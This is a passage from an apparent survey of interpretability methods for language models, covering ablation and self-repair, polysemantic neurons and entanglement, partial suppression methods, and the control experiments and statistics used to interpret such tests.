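Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighboring layers add to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, each layer's output tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 would mean exactly opposite directions). Doubling a layer's output made the next layer oppose it more, while removing the output often made the next layer write in the missing layer's direction instead. The researchers caution that removal puts the model in an unnatural state, and that the response to removal may have a separate cause. The pattern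 was absent from GPT-2, where Wang and colleagues found the backup heads, so it can't explain every case of self-repair.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, go further and argue that self-repair is nothing more than existing opposition that the ablation releases. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, pairing each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53 to 57% of the effect on the verdict. The researchers moved these core neurons between their value on the statement itself (a dose of +1) and their value on its partner (−1). At each dose, they measured how much later units supported the right verdict. Most followed a straight line:

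contribution = baseline + slope × dose

Of the 81 neurons and directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative, meaning that the unit helped more as the core's signal weakened. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two others to within about 9% of each unit's range, whereas a backup that switches on only after serious damage would stay flat and then rise. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten relevant heads that could be tested on indirect object identification followed the same linear pattern, all with negative slopes.

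This is good evidence that the units respond gradually over the natural range of activity, but weaker evidence that they were already opposing the core. A unit with a baseline of 1 and a slope of −1 contributes nothing at a dose of +1, so it fits the line despite being dormant in the intact network. Many of the units in the true-or-false task did oppose the right verdict before any intervention. But according to Gong and colleagues, the eight backup heads in GPT-2 together added 0.57 toward the right name in the intact network, so as a group they were not opposing it. Ahmad and colleagues also selected units whose output vectors pointed to words about truth or falsity, and they used only one task apart from the GPT-2 check.

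The dose scale also shows why the choice of ablation affects compensation. The neuron from the ablation section has an activity of 6 for plural subjects and 4 for singular ones. Mean ablation sets it to 5, which is a dose of 0 on every sentence. Zero ablation sets it to 0, which is a dose of −5 on plural sentences, five times as far from the midpoint as the singular value. On singular sentences it is a dose of +5, which exaggerates the correct signal. Under zero ablation, other units that respond to this neuron may therefore compensate in opposite directions on the two kinds of sentence.

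### Redundancy without a response

Sometimes the other units don't need to change when one is removed, because several already carry the same information. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, Oskin (2026) trained a 125-million-parameter language model in which some MLP units compute explicit combinations such as "A and not B". One unit in the first layer fired on frequent tokens such as commas and "the", but not on content words. Removing its output changed the prediction loss by less than 0.001 nats, equivalent to changing the correct token's probability by about 0.1% of its value. Removing the direction that separates function words from content words raised the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction of the same length. This removes the feature from the output of every unit in that layer that writes it. For a unit that tracked sentence boundaries, the ratio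 was 228.

The single-unit result alone would have suggested that the model doesn't use the distinction. But a ratio of 148 doesn't show that the loss was large, because removing a random direction may cause almost no loss. Activity also probably varies more along a direction chosen for its meaning than along a random one, so a direction with equally variable activity would be a stricter control.

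Oskin also removed whole blocks of these logical units. Removing the blocks in all 12 layers at once raised the loss by 5.16 nats, while the increases from removing each layer's block separately add up to about 3.5 nats. The difference is consistent with layers that compensate for one another. But removing the same number of randomly chosen ordinary units raised the loss by 4.63 nats, so much of the 5.16-nat increase may come from general disruption.

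### Remedies and their costs

Joint ablation tests suspected backups directly, but requires knowing which units to remove together. To narrow the search, Gong and colleagues first remove a known set of units, then rank every other unit by how much more its own ablation matters than before. This takes two runs per candidate. When they removed the name mover heads in GPT-2 small, a documented backup head outranked another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best ranking based on the intact network. The figure fell to 40% when they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so the method was finding backups specifically for the name movers. In 12 tests on other sets of heads, the ranking agreed with measured repair in 11, but the average correlation was only 0.12, which makes the ranking a weak guide outside the best-known circuit.

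Ablating more heads together doesn't always do more damage. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) replaced the activity of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small with activity from sentences with other names. This lowered the logit difference by 3.68, whereas replacing only the 26 heads in the published circuit lowered it by about 4.7.

They also describe a check that doesn't require knowing which components are backups. The experimenter patches a unit in both directions and subtracts the denoising effect from the noising effect, counting both as positive when the unit helps. If either A or B is enough on its own, corrupting A has an effect of 0 but restoring A in a corrupted run has an effect of 3, so the difference is −3. This difference is the interaction between A and everything in the network that bypasses it. It was negative for backup heads, which is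 why noising made them look unimportant. The difference shrinks when the two prompts produce similar activity, so a pair of nearly identical prompts can hide the problem.

Another remedy is to hold later units at their original values while ablating the candidate. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the eight backup heads, the logit difference fell by 0.85 in total, three times the 0.28 measured without freezing. But freezing can hide a real effect. If A normally acts through B, holding B fixed blocks A's contribution along with any compensation. The frozen network is also in a state that no input would produce, since B still reflects a signal that is no longer there. Freezing only the normalization factor removes the rescaling effect without blocking routes through other units.

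Measuring direct effects avoids compensation and needs only one ordinary run, in which the experimenter applies the logit lens to each unit's output. But this misses units that affect the network's output through later units. Early layers in Chinchilla, for example, had large total effects and almost no direct effect. The direct effect can also overstate a unit's importance, because later units may erase part of its output even in the intact network. Direct and total effects measure different things, so reporting both is more informative than reporting only one.

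The strictest remedy is to require that the supposedly irrelevant parts be removable in every combination. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, build this requirement into parameter decomposition, a method that splits a network's weight matrices into a sum of simple pieces. For each input, a second network learns to estimate which pieces matter and is trained to select as few as possible. The original network's output must stay the same when any combination of the unselected pieces is removed or weakened.

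Under this requirement, a method can't dismiss both A and B when either is enough for the behavior, because removing them together would break it. The method also can't dismiss units just because their effects cancel. If A adds 2 and B subtracts 2, removing both is harmless but removing only one is not, so the method has to count both as important. However, the requirement doesn't identify every backup. When either A or B is enough, a method can select A and dismiss B, since the behavior survives whenever A is kept.

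Checking every combination is also impossible in practice. In a small four-layer language model, Bushnaq and colleagues found about 10,000 active pieces, of which an average of 205 mattered at each token. The rest can be present or absent in about 2 to the power of 9,800 ways, so the researchers sampled combinations at random and used gradients to search for the most damaging ones. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of this search, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160, so some ways of removing supposedly irrelevant pieces still change the predictions greatly. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness to such searches wouldn't necessarily be desirable, but it remains unclear how much searching a decomposition should have to withstand.

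## Entanglement: units that carry more than one concept

Ablating more units covers more of those that carry the target concept and leaves fewer backups, but it is also more likely to remove units that other concepts depend on. Two concepts are entangled when changing the units for one also changes the other. In that case, damage to the target behavior is weak evidence that the ablated units are specific to the target concept.

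### Where entanglement comes from

A unit can have several roles. Researchers call neurons that respond to apparently unrelated things polysemantic. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds "John" to the residual stream both in prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in prompts about who wrote the Bible's fourth Gospel. An experimenter who found this neuron using questions about the Bible and ablated it might also make the model worse at answering questions about hacking tools.

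Superposition is one explanation for units that carry more than one concept. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) proposes that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them almost perpendicular directions. Two random directions in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3 8B's residual stream typically have a cosine of about 1/64, and far more than 4,096 directions can fit with overlaps that small. Each active concept slightly disturbs the others, which does little harm if few are active at once.

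*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that a neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a network has two neurons and represents two concepts, A along the direction (1, 1)/√2 and B along (1, −1)/√2. The directions are perpendicular, yet each neuron contributes to both concepts. When an input contains A at strength 1 and no B, the neurons' activations are (0.71, 0.71). Zeroing the first neuron leaves (0, 0.71), which has a strength of 0.5 along A and −0.5 along B. The ablation removes only half of A and adds a false signal about B. Removing A's direction instead sets A to zero and leaves B unchanged, so the experimenter can avoid this kind of entanglement by ablating directions rather than neurons.

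Concepts can also share a computation, as the overlap between units for different kinds of grammatical agreement suggests. If "the keys are" and "these keys" both require the network to work out that "keys" is plural, disrupting that step will damage both. Choosing different units for that step cannot separate the two behaviors, and the joint damage correctly reflects how the network works.

### How overlapping directions interfere

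Let a and b be directions of length 1 for concepts A and B, and let ρ = a·b be their overlap. On an input that contains only B, at a strength of 1, the activity is b. Removing A's direction leaves

b′ = b − ρa

The strength along b falls from 1 to 1 − ρ². For example, if a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8), then ρ = 0.6 and b′ = (0, 0.8), which has a strength of 0.64 along b. The ablation has weakened B by 36%, even though A was absent from the input.

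When the overlap is small, amplification interferes more, because adding αa to the stream raises the strength along b by αρ, which is proportional to the overlap rather than its square.

| Overlap ρ | Loss of B when A's direction is removed | Rise in B when A is raised by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 36% | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 0.9 |

With an overlap of 0.1, ablating A would probably have no noticeable effect on B, but strongly amplifying A could still bring B into the output.

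These figures assume that later layers read B along b. They could instead read it along r = (0, 1.25), which gives 1 for b and 0 for a. That reading stays at 1 when A's direction is removed, and amplifying A doesn't change it. The overlap between two directions therefore shows how much interference is possible, but the actual amount depends on how later layers read the concepts. A network with more concepts than dimensions can't have a direction like r for every concept.

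### The cross-effect table

To measure entanglement, the experimenter finds the units for each of two concepts, ablates one set at a time, and measures the damage to both tasks. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, in three invented cases.

| Case | Units removed | Task A | Task B | Selectivity | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly separate units | For A | 20 | 4 | 16 | 28 |
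| | For B | 6 | 18 | 12 | |
| Task A is easier to damage | For A | 20 | 4 | 16 | 14 |
| | For B | 12 | 10 | −2 | |
| No specific units | For A | 16 | 4 | 12 | 9 |
| | For B | 4 | 1 | −3 | |

A set's selectivity is the damage to its own task minus the damage to the other task. If both sets have positive selectivity, the result is a double dissociation. The interaction is the sum of the two selectivities. It compares sets of units across tasks, unlike the interaction between two units used to detect compensation.

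In the case where task A is easier to damage, removing B's units hurts task A more than task B, so there is no double dissociation. But each task still loses more when its own units are removed (20 against 12 for task A, and 10 against 4 for task B). If 6 points of each loss on task A come from its general fragility, subtracting them gives selectivities of 10 for A's units and 4 for B's, and the interaction stays at 14. The interaction can therefore detect task-specific units even when a difference in difficulty prevents a double dissociation.

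However, a positive interaction doesn't prove that any units are specific to one task. In the last case, removing A's units does four times as much damage as removing B's on both tasks, and task A is four times as easy to damage as task B. These two general differences multiply, which is enough to produce an interaction of 9. The losses on task B reveal the problem, because they are larger without A's units than without B's own. Experimenters should report all four losses, since the selectivities and the interaction don't show this.

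### Chinese and English neurons

Wu and colleagues made this comparison for Chinese and English in 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They used 32 matched sentences in each language to rank the neurons and another 12 to measure how much zeroing the top-ranked ones raised the prediction loss. With the gradient × activation ranking, the interaction was significantly positive in all 17 models, but both sets of neurons were significantly selective in only 5.

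| Model | Selectivity, Chinese neurons | Selectivity, English neurons | Interaction | Double dissociation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | +2.8 | +3.7 | +6.5 | Yes |
| Ministral-8B | +6.8 | +1.1 | +7.9 | Yes |
| Gemma 2 27B | +7.1 | +0.3 | +7.4 | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +9.8 | −0.7 | +9.1 | No |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +8.8 | −4.2 | +4.6 | No |

The Chinese neurons account for most of the interaction in every model except Qwen3-32B. In seven models, removing the English neurons raised the loss on Chinese more than on English on average, by 4.2 more in Llama 3.1 70B. The positive interactions therefore show only that the two sets of neurons affect the two languages differently, not that ablation hurts the targeted language more in every model, as Wu and colleagues conclude. The selectivities don't rule out that Chinese is easier to damage and the Chinese neurons are more important overall.

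Some of the apparent entanglement comes from the method used to pick the neurons, since the English neurons were selective in most models when ranked by firing strength. The gradient ranking also tends to pick general-purpose neurons, so its "English" set may include many that the model needs for both languages.

On an example sentence, removing the Chinese neurons of Llama 3.1 8B raised the average surprisal (the negative logarithm of the right token's probability) by 10.7 nats in Chinese and 0.5 in English. Guessing uniformly among the model's roughly 128,000 tokens would give a surprisal of 11.8 nats, so the model probably did about as badly as guessing on the Chinese sentence, or worse. Zeroing the neurons may have put the model in an unnatural state as well as removing information. Wu and colleagues suggest repeating the test with mean ablation and more sentences.

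### Emotion neurons in audio models

Ablation can affect other concepts much less when the neurons are chosen for a clear preference for one concept. In *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026) tested three models that take speech as input. Each model received a clip and chose the speaker's emotion from five options in random order. For each emotion, the researchers recorded how often each MLP neuron's activation was positive on clips the model had classified correctly. They ranked the neurons in several ways, zeroed the top 0.5%, and tested the model on new clips. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over three datasets.

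| Ranking | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, same emotion | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, other emotions | Audio Flamingo 3, same emotion | Audio Flamingo 3, other emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often the neuron is active for the emotion | −7.6 | −7.3 | −34.6 | −35.3 |
| Difference from its average over all emotions | −13.1 | +0.2 | −15.2 | −2.0 |
| Margin over the runner-up emotion | −13.5 | +1.8 | −14.6 | +0.7 |

Zeroing random neurons changed accuracy by less than half a point in both models. In Audio Flamingo 3, zeroing the neurons most often active for an emotion reduced accuracy the most, but these neurons were evidently general-purpose. Without them the model did no better than guessing, whichever emotion they were selected for. An experimenter who had tested only anger neurons on angry clips would have seen a large drop in accuracy and might have concluded that the model has neurons for anger.

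The neurons selected by the two contrastive rankings had a strong effect on the target emotion and almost none on the others. This is partly due to the selection method, because the margin ranking gives a neuron a positive score for only one emotion, which leaves little room for shared neurons in the sets. The results show that some neurons are specific to one emotion, but not that most of the neurons a model uses to recognize that emotion are specific to it.

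Accuracy on the target emotion can also fall because the model has become less likely to predict that label, whatever the input. In Qwen2.5-Omni, zeroing the margin-ranked neurons lowered accuracy on the target emotion by 13.5 points but raised it by 1.8 on each of the other four, as expected if the model wrongly predicted the target label less often. Overall accuracy fell by about 1.3 points. Amplifying the same neurons raised accuracy on the target by 2.7 points and lowered it by 0.6 on each of the others, so overall accuracy barely changed. These neurons clearly influence which emotion the model predicts, but the evidence that they help it tell emotions apart is weaker.

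Zhao and colleagues found that zeroing more neurons did more damage to the target emotion, but also to other emotions. Raising the gain produced larger increases in the target emotion, but also affected others somewhat. The team chose 0.5% as a compromise. Han and colleagues found the same trade-off for language and reasoning neurons.

The sets also seem to interfere with one another. At the highest gain, amplifying the neurons for all five emotions together lowered Kimi-Audio's accuracy from 57.4% to 53.2% on one dataset, but raised Audio Flamingo 3's from 51.9% to 54.0% on another. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the emotions compete in later layers, but they did not test this directly by amplifying pairs of emotions.

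### The dispute over whether neurons have one main role

How often such problems arise depends partly on how many neurons are polysemantic, which came into dispute in late 2026. That October, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two "poles". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. In 2023, by comparison, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

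Cammarata attributes most apparent polysemanticity to the way neurons grow during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The final set of inputs looks arbitrary to anyone who hasn't followed how the neuron developed. Some other neurons look polysemantic because of limited tools. A neuron that responds to the Titanic seemed to respond to unrelated things as well, but it was often detecting that "boat" was about to come next. One tool missed this because it showed only the preceding text. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as a single thing.

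In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that routes each token to a few groups of neurons called experts. When they zeroed the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations at each step, the prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They also traced which neurons drive a given neuron and which use its output. Most neurons had either a single function or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect, though Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

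In work for Anthropic's fellows program, Shone and Dunlap studied both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the residual stream. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they report that the output vectors of selected neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do.

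These findings are encouraging for experimenters who ablate neurons, but they don't make cross-effects unlikely. The 1% figure concerns only concepts contributed at the same moment. The John neuron may contribute only one concept on any given prompt, yet ablating it affects prompts about the Bible and prompts about password cracking. Zeroing a neuron also removes both of its poles. If 90% of poles have one main job and the two poles are independent, only about 81% of neurons have one main job at each pole, so a set of 100 would include about 19 that don't. Even a neuron with a single job, such as detecting plural nouns, can contribute to many behaviors.

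*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, November 2026) challenged the claim about sparsity because Goodfire's figures came from one model. The study measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep at every token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%.

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
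| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The share of neurons needed fell as models got larger, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3, but the number needed rose because larger models have many more neurons. For the model that Goodfire tested, inneratom-ai found that the same rule keeps about 18% of active neurons, not 7.8%, when the always-on expert is counted.

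This is a good argument against calling the computation simple, but it is weak evidence about how many roles each neuron has. A larger model could need more neurons because it uses more concepts at each token, with one neuron for each concept. The result matters more for coverage, since a test on a large model may have to include many more units. A labeling study would test the 90% figure directly, but none has been done yet.

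Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects a well-trained transformer working near its full capacity to use something like superposition in the residual stream, but not in its MLP neurons. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that the stream needs compression more than the neurons do. In Llama 3 8B, for example, about 459,000 MLP neurons write to a stream of only 4,096 dimensions, so their output vectors must overlap. Linsefors also cites parameter decomposition, which found fewer active pieces in the MLPs than there are neurons.

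If this view is right, the risk of entanglement depends heavily on the type of unit. The risk would be especially high in experiments on coordinates of the stream, such as those that found arithmetic units whose removal hurt theory of mind. Arora and colleagues' finding that circuits made of MLP neurons are as sparse as circuits made of SAE features also fits this view, but a sparse circuit for one task may still share neurons with circuits for other tasks.

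### Suppressing only part of a unit's activity

If a shared unit takes different values for different concepts, the experimenter can limit the intervention to values typical of the target concept. Range masking does this by zeroing the unit only when its activity is within 2.5 standard deviations of its average for that concept. If a unit averages 10 on sports news and 4 on business news, with a standard deviation of 1 on both, masking values from 7.5 to 12.5 removes nearly all of its activity on sports and almost none on business.

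When the ranges overlap, the experimenter can weaken the activity in proportion to the probability that it came from the target. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, call this attenuation via posterior probabilities (APP):

new activity = (1 − p) × old activity

Here p is the probability of the target concept given the unit's activity, assuming all the concepts in the test are equally common. Suppose the standard deviation in the example is 2. At an activity of 10, p is 0.99 and APP lowers the activity to 0.1. At 7, p is 0.5 and APP lowers the activity to 3.5. An activity of 4 is outside the range for sports, so APP leaves it unchanged.

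Fereidouni and colleagues compared these methods in Gemma 2 2B, first on coordinates of the residual stream and then on SAE features. For news topics, they subtracted the average drop in accuracy on the other topics from the drop on the target topic. They also measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text.

| Method | Coordinates: specificity | Coordinates: rise in perplexity | SAE features: specificity | SAE features: rise in perplexity |
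|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero the units completely | 9.6 points | 16.9 | 60.2 points | 4.8 |
| Zero them within the range | 8.1 points | 1.0 | 58.7 points | 0.5 |
| APP | 34.7 points | 0.4 | 60.1 points | 0.2 |

Range masking had nearly the same specificity as complete zeroing but did far less general damage. APP was much more specific on coordinates, though complete zeroing was more specific for two of the five datasets. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because APP acts on every unit in the layer while the other two methods act only on the most active ones.

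Complete zeroing has another problem that accuracy doesn't show. With SAE features, it reduced the model's confidence in the right label by almost the same amount for every topic. The reductions for the target topic and the others differed by only 0.006, compared with 0.44 with APP. The 60.2 points of specificity therefore came from a model whose confidence had collapsed on all topics.

SAE features made every method in the table more specific, but they didn't remove entanglement. Of the 80 most active coordinates of the stream for each part of speech, about 38% were common to all four parts of speech tested. For an SAE with 16,000 features, the overlap was about 18%, and larger SAEs had less. Because the comparison didn't include MLP neurons, it doesn't show that SAE features are less entangled than they are.

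Partial suppression also limits what a causal test can show, because it depends on the current input and so doesn't remove all of the unit's information. In the sports example, APP leaves a typical unit near 0 on sports and at 4 on business, and a new classifier could easily tell the topics apart from those values. If performance falls, the network depends on the unit having its usual high values for sports, but if performance doesn't change, later layers may still be using the difference. The method also protects only the concepts in the dataset. If the unit does something unrelated to news at an activity of 10, the intervention will disrupt that too.

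### Scoring change and isolation

RAVEL, a benchmark from 2024, uses patching to test whether a method can change one attribute of something without changing the others. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, give the example of moving Paris to another continent. The experimenter runs Llama 2 7B on "Paris is in the continent of" and replaces the supposed continent feature with its value from a sentence about Tokyo. The answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". After the same patch on a prompt about the language people speak in Paris, the answer should still be "French". Two scores measure this:

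- Cause is the share of patches that change the target attribute to its value for the other entity.
- Iso is the share of patches that leave another attribute unchanged, averaged over all the other attributes.

The overall score is the average of Cause and Iso. On prompts that the model normally answers correctly, an intervention that does nothing scores 0% on Cause and 100% on Iso, which averages to 50%. Replacing the entire representation of Paris with that of Tokyo would ideally score 100% on Cause and near 0% on Iso, which also averages to about 50%. So only scores above 50% are evidence of separation.

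| Method | Score on new entities | Score on new prompt templates |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole state | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| SAE features | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Learned set of coordinates | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| Learned set of coordinates, trained on both goals | 53.7% | 53.9% |
| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| DAS, trained on both goals | 60.1% | 65.6% |

The SAE features did no better than leaving the model unchanged, which may be due to how Huang and colleagues selected them. They trained a classifier to read each attribute from the features and kept those with large weights, but Arad and colleagues found that features that can be used to detect a concept often have little effect on the output. The learned methods had an advantage because they were trained on patched outputs. DAS did best when it was trained both to change the target attribute and to preserve the others, but even then it was far from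 separating them completely.

An imperfect score can mean that the method is poor or that the network doesn't keep the attributes separate. A city's country determines its continent, so a network may derive the continent from the country, and then no feature could change the country alone. Huang and colleagues note that evidence of such entanglement would itself show how the model organizes its knowledge. A low score from a single method doesn't establish entanglement, since a better method may separate the attributes.

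### Separating concepts during training

A developer can avoid some of these difficulties by deciding in advance where the network will represent a concept. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* describes a small autoencoder that compresses colors to four or five numbers and reconstructs them. During training, an extra penalty pulled examples labeled "red" toward one axis. Anchoring red took only about 83 labeled examples out of 96,064, and some of the labels were deliberately wrong.

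The researchers removed the part of the activity that pointed toward red. Each color's reconstruction error followed the square of its overlap with red, as the formula for two directions predicts. Red lost the most, orange lost some, and cyan was unaffected. They then tried to remove red permanently by zeroing the weights that read and write its axis. This also damaged cyan, and the fit between predicted and measured damage (R², where 1 is perfect) was only 0.37.

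Anchoring had fixed red's position but hadn't prevented other colors from sharing its axis. Cyan is red's opposite on the color wheel, so it was probably at the negative end. Removing only the positive part of the activity would leave cyan intact at that end, while zeroing the weights removes both ends. Zeroing a neuron that does different things at positive and negative activity risks the same kind of loss.

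In a second version, further penalties pushed all colors away from the axis early in training, and red then moved into the empty space. Zeroing the weights removed red without measurable damage to cyan or other colors, and the fit rose to 0.98. The error for red was about 0.34, close to the one third predicted from the geometry. A concept can evidently be easy to suppress even when it shares a dimension, but permanent removal requires a dimension that no other concept shares.

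Gradient routing, a related method, masks training updates so that examples of a concept change only the weights in a chosen part of the network. Like anchoring, it tolerates imperfect labels and lets the developer ablate the chosen part later. Gradient routing limits which weights change, while anchoring shapes the network's activity directly.

Neither method can separate concepts in a network already trained without it. Anchoring is also limited because its evidence comes from a tiny network with one route from input to output. In a transformer, residual connections could carry the concept around the reserved dimension, and attention could bring it back from earlier tokens. An experimenter would therefore still need to check coverage and measure the effects on other tasks.

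## Controls and statistics

Suppose zeroing 1% of a model's neurons lowers its accuracy on plural verbs by 24 points. The neurons may carry grammatical number, but it's also possible that removing any other 1% would have done as much damage, or that the model needs these neurons for everything it does. Each of the usual controls rules out one such alternative.

| Control | False conclusion it prevents |
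|---|---|
| Random units, with the same number in each layer | The selected units matter, when removing any set of that size does similar damage |
| Random units with similar typical activity | The selected units carry the concept, when they are just unusually active |
| Units selected for another concept | The units are specific to the concept, when many tasks depend on them |
| Random directions of the same length | The direction represents the concept, when any push of that size changes the output |
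| An unrelated task | The model has lost one ability, when it has become worse at everything |
| A check of fluency | The model has lost the concept, when it can no longer produce sensible text |

### Choosing fair comparisons

A random set should match the selected set in everything except its relation to the concept, including the types of unit it contains. In Llama 3.2 3B, whole MLP blocks make up about 4% of the components that Li and Subramani ranked, but up to 41% of the set selected for a task. A random set drawn without regard to type would consist mostly of attention heads, and removing it would probably do less damage. Li and Subramani therefore drew random sets from outside the selected set, with the same number of heads and blocks. For most tasks, removing the selected components still lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones.

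Removing the components selected for a different task did nearly as much damage as removing a task's own. With one ranking method, removing a task's own components lowered its score by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's, because the sets consisted largely of the same MLP blocks. A comparison with only random sets would have suggested that each task had its own components.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) used most of these controls together in *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information*. They asked models that take speech as input whether a person describing a picture was cognitively healthy or impaired. For each answer, they selected the 0.5% of MLP neurons whose activation was most often positive for that group of speakers compared with the other group. Twelve combinations of model and input format were reliable enough to test, which gave 24 sets of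 neurons. Zeroing the "healthy" neurons should push the model toward answering "impaired", and vice versa.

Zhao and colleagues compared each set of neurons with 20 random sets that had the same number of neurons in every layer. Seven of the 24 sets had a significantly larger effect than the random sets, in the predicted direction. In Kimi-Audio, zeroing one set of "healthy" neurons reversed 88% of the model's correct "healthy" answers, while zeroing random neurons reversed 16%. For the eight sets with the largest effects, they then drew random neurons that were also active about as often and as strongly as the neurons in the set. Six of the eight passed this stricter test.

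They also asked the models an unrelated question, whether the same speakers were male or female. Zeroing the four sets of neurons with the strongest effects on the health question left these answers unchanged, whereas zeroing neurons selected for gender had a strong effect. Because both questions used the same recordings and two-option format, the neurons' effect on the health question can't come from general damage to the models' ability to process speech or answer such questions.

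In the amplification tests, adding the average difference in activity between the two groups of speakers changed the models' answers steadily as the strength increased. Random directions of the same length did about as well, so the result is not good evidence that this direction in particular is responsible. For a single neuron, the equivalent control is a neuron for something else, such as the neurons for other entities that Yona and colleagues injected.

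### Checking that the model still works

Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, zeroed 1% of the weights that six models rely on across languages. They then tested how well the models' activity predicted brain scans of people listening to a story. The correlation between predicted and actual scans fell by 60%. But the perplexity of Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary text also rose, from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Guessing uniformly among the model's roughly 152,000 tokens would give a perplexity of about 152,000, so the damaged model did far worse than that.

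Cui and colleagues accept that this general collapse may explain part of the result, and that removing random weights doesn't fully rule this out. They suggest varying the amount removed and comparing the selected weights with a set matched by how much its removal damages language modeling, rather than by number of weights. An experimenter should at least report perplexity on ordinary text and read some of the model's output, because a two-option test can hide a collapse.

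### Combining the controls

A single contrast combines the random units with the unrelated task:

contrast = (target drop, selected units − target drop, random units) − (unrelated drop, selected units − unrelated drop, random units)

In these four invented cases, removing the selected units always lowers accuracy on the target task by 24 points.

| Case | Target: selected | Target: random | Unrelated: selected | Unrelated: random | Contrast |
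|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific units | 24 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 15 |
| Any removal does this much damage | 24 | 22 | 20 | 19 | 1 |
| General-purpose units | 24 | 4 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| General-purpose units and a fragile target task | 24 | 4 | 12 | 2 | 10 |

For the specific units, the contrast is (24 − 6) − (8 − 5) = 15. It would be close to zero if removing any units did similar damage, and zero if the selected units mattered equally for both tasks.

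The last case is a false positive because general differences between units and between tasks multiply, as in the cross-effect table. An experimenter can detect this by comparing the ratios, which are equal here (24/4 = 12/2 = 6) but differ in the case with specific units (4 and 1.6). It also helps to use several unrelated tasks, including some as fragile as the target. Replacing the random units with units selected for the unrelated task turns the contrast into the interaction in the cross-effect table.

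### Results that a control overturned

In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) trained small bilingual models on English and one of 15 other languages. They selected the 5% of units that responded most to grammatical English sentences compared with ungrammatical ones, and zeroed them. Zeroing selected coordinates of the residual stream reduced accuracy on grammar, but zeroing random coordinates reduced it by almost the same amount. Inside the attention and MLP layers, zeroing selected units reduced accuracy by about 3%, compared with less than 1% for random units. Without the random controls, both experiments would have seemed to show that the selected units were specifically responsible for grammar.

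This result depends on the prompt. When Issam and colleagues placed a translation into the model's other language before the sentence, zeroing the selected coordinates reduced performance by nearly 5%, more than zeroing the selected units inside the layers did. They suggest that the translation moves grammatical processing to the last layers, where little of the network remains to compensate. Zeroing random coordinates also did more harm in this condition, so part of the 5% drop is general disruption.

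The choice of outcome can matter as much as the choice of control. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) tried to change a model's answers to factual questions, for example from the capital of one state to the capital of another. They took features of Gemma 2 2B from a transcoder, a second model that imitates the MLPs using a few active features at a time. They grouped these features by concept, then suppressed those for the old answer and amplified those for the new one. As controls, they used random sets with the same number of features in each layer, drawn from outside all the concept groups.

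| Topic | Old answer gone: selected | Old answer gone: random | New answer given: selected | New answer given: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 92.8% | 83.4% | 31.4% | 4.6% |
| Authors of books | 64.4% | 88.1% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
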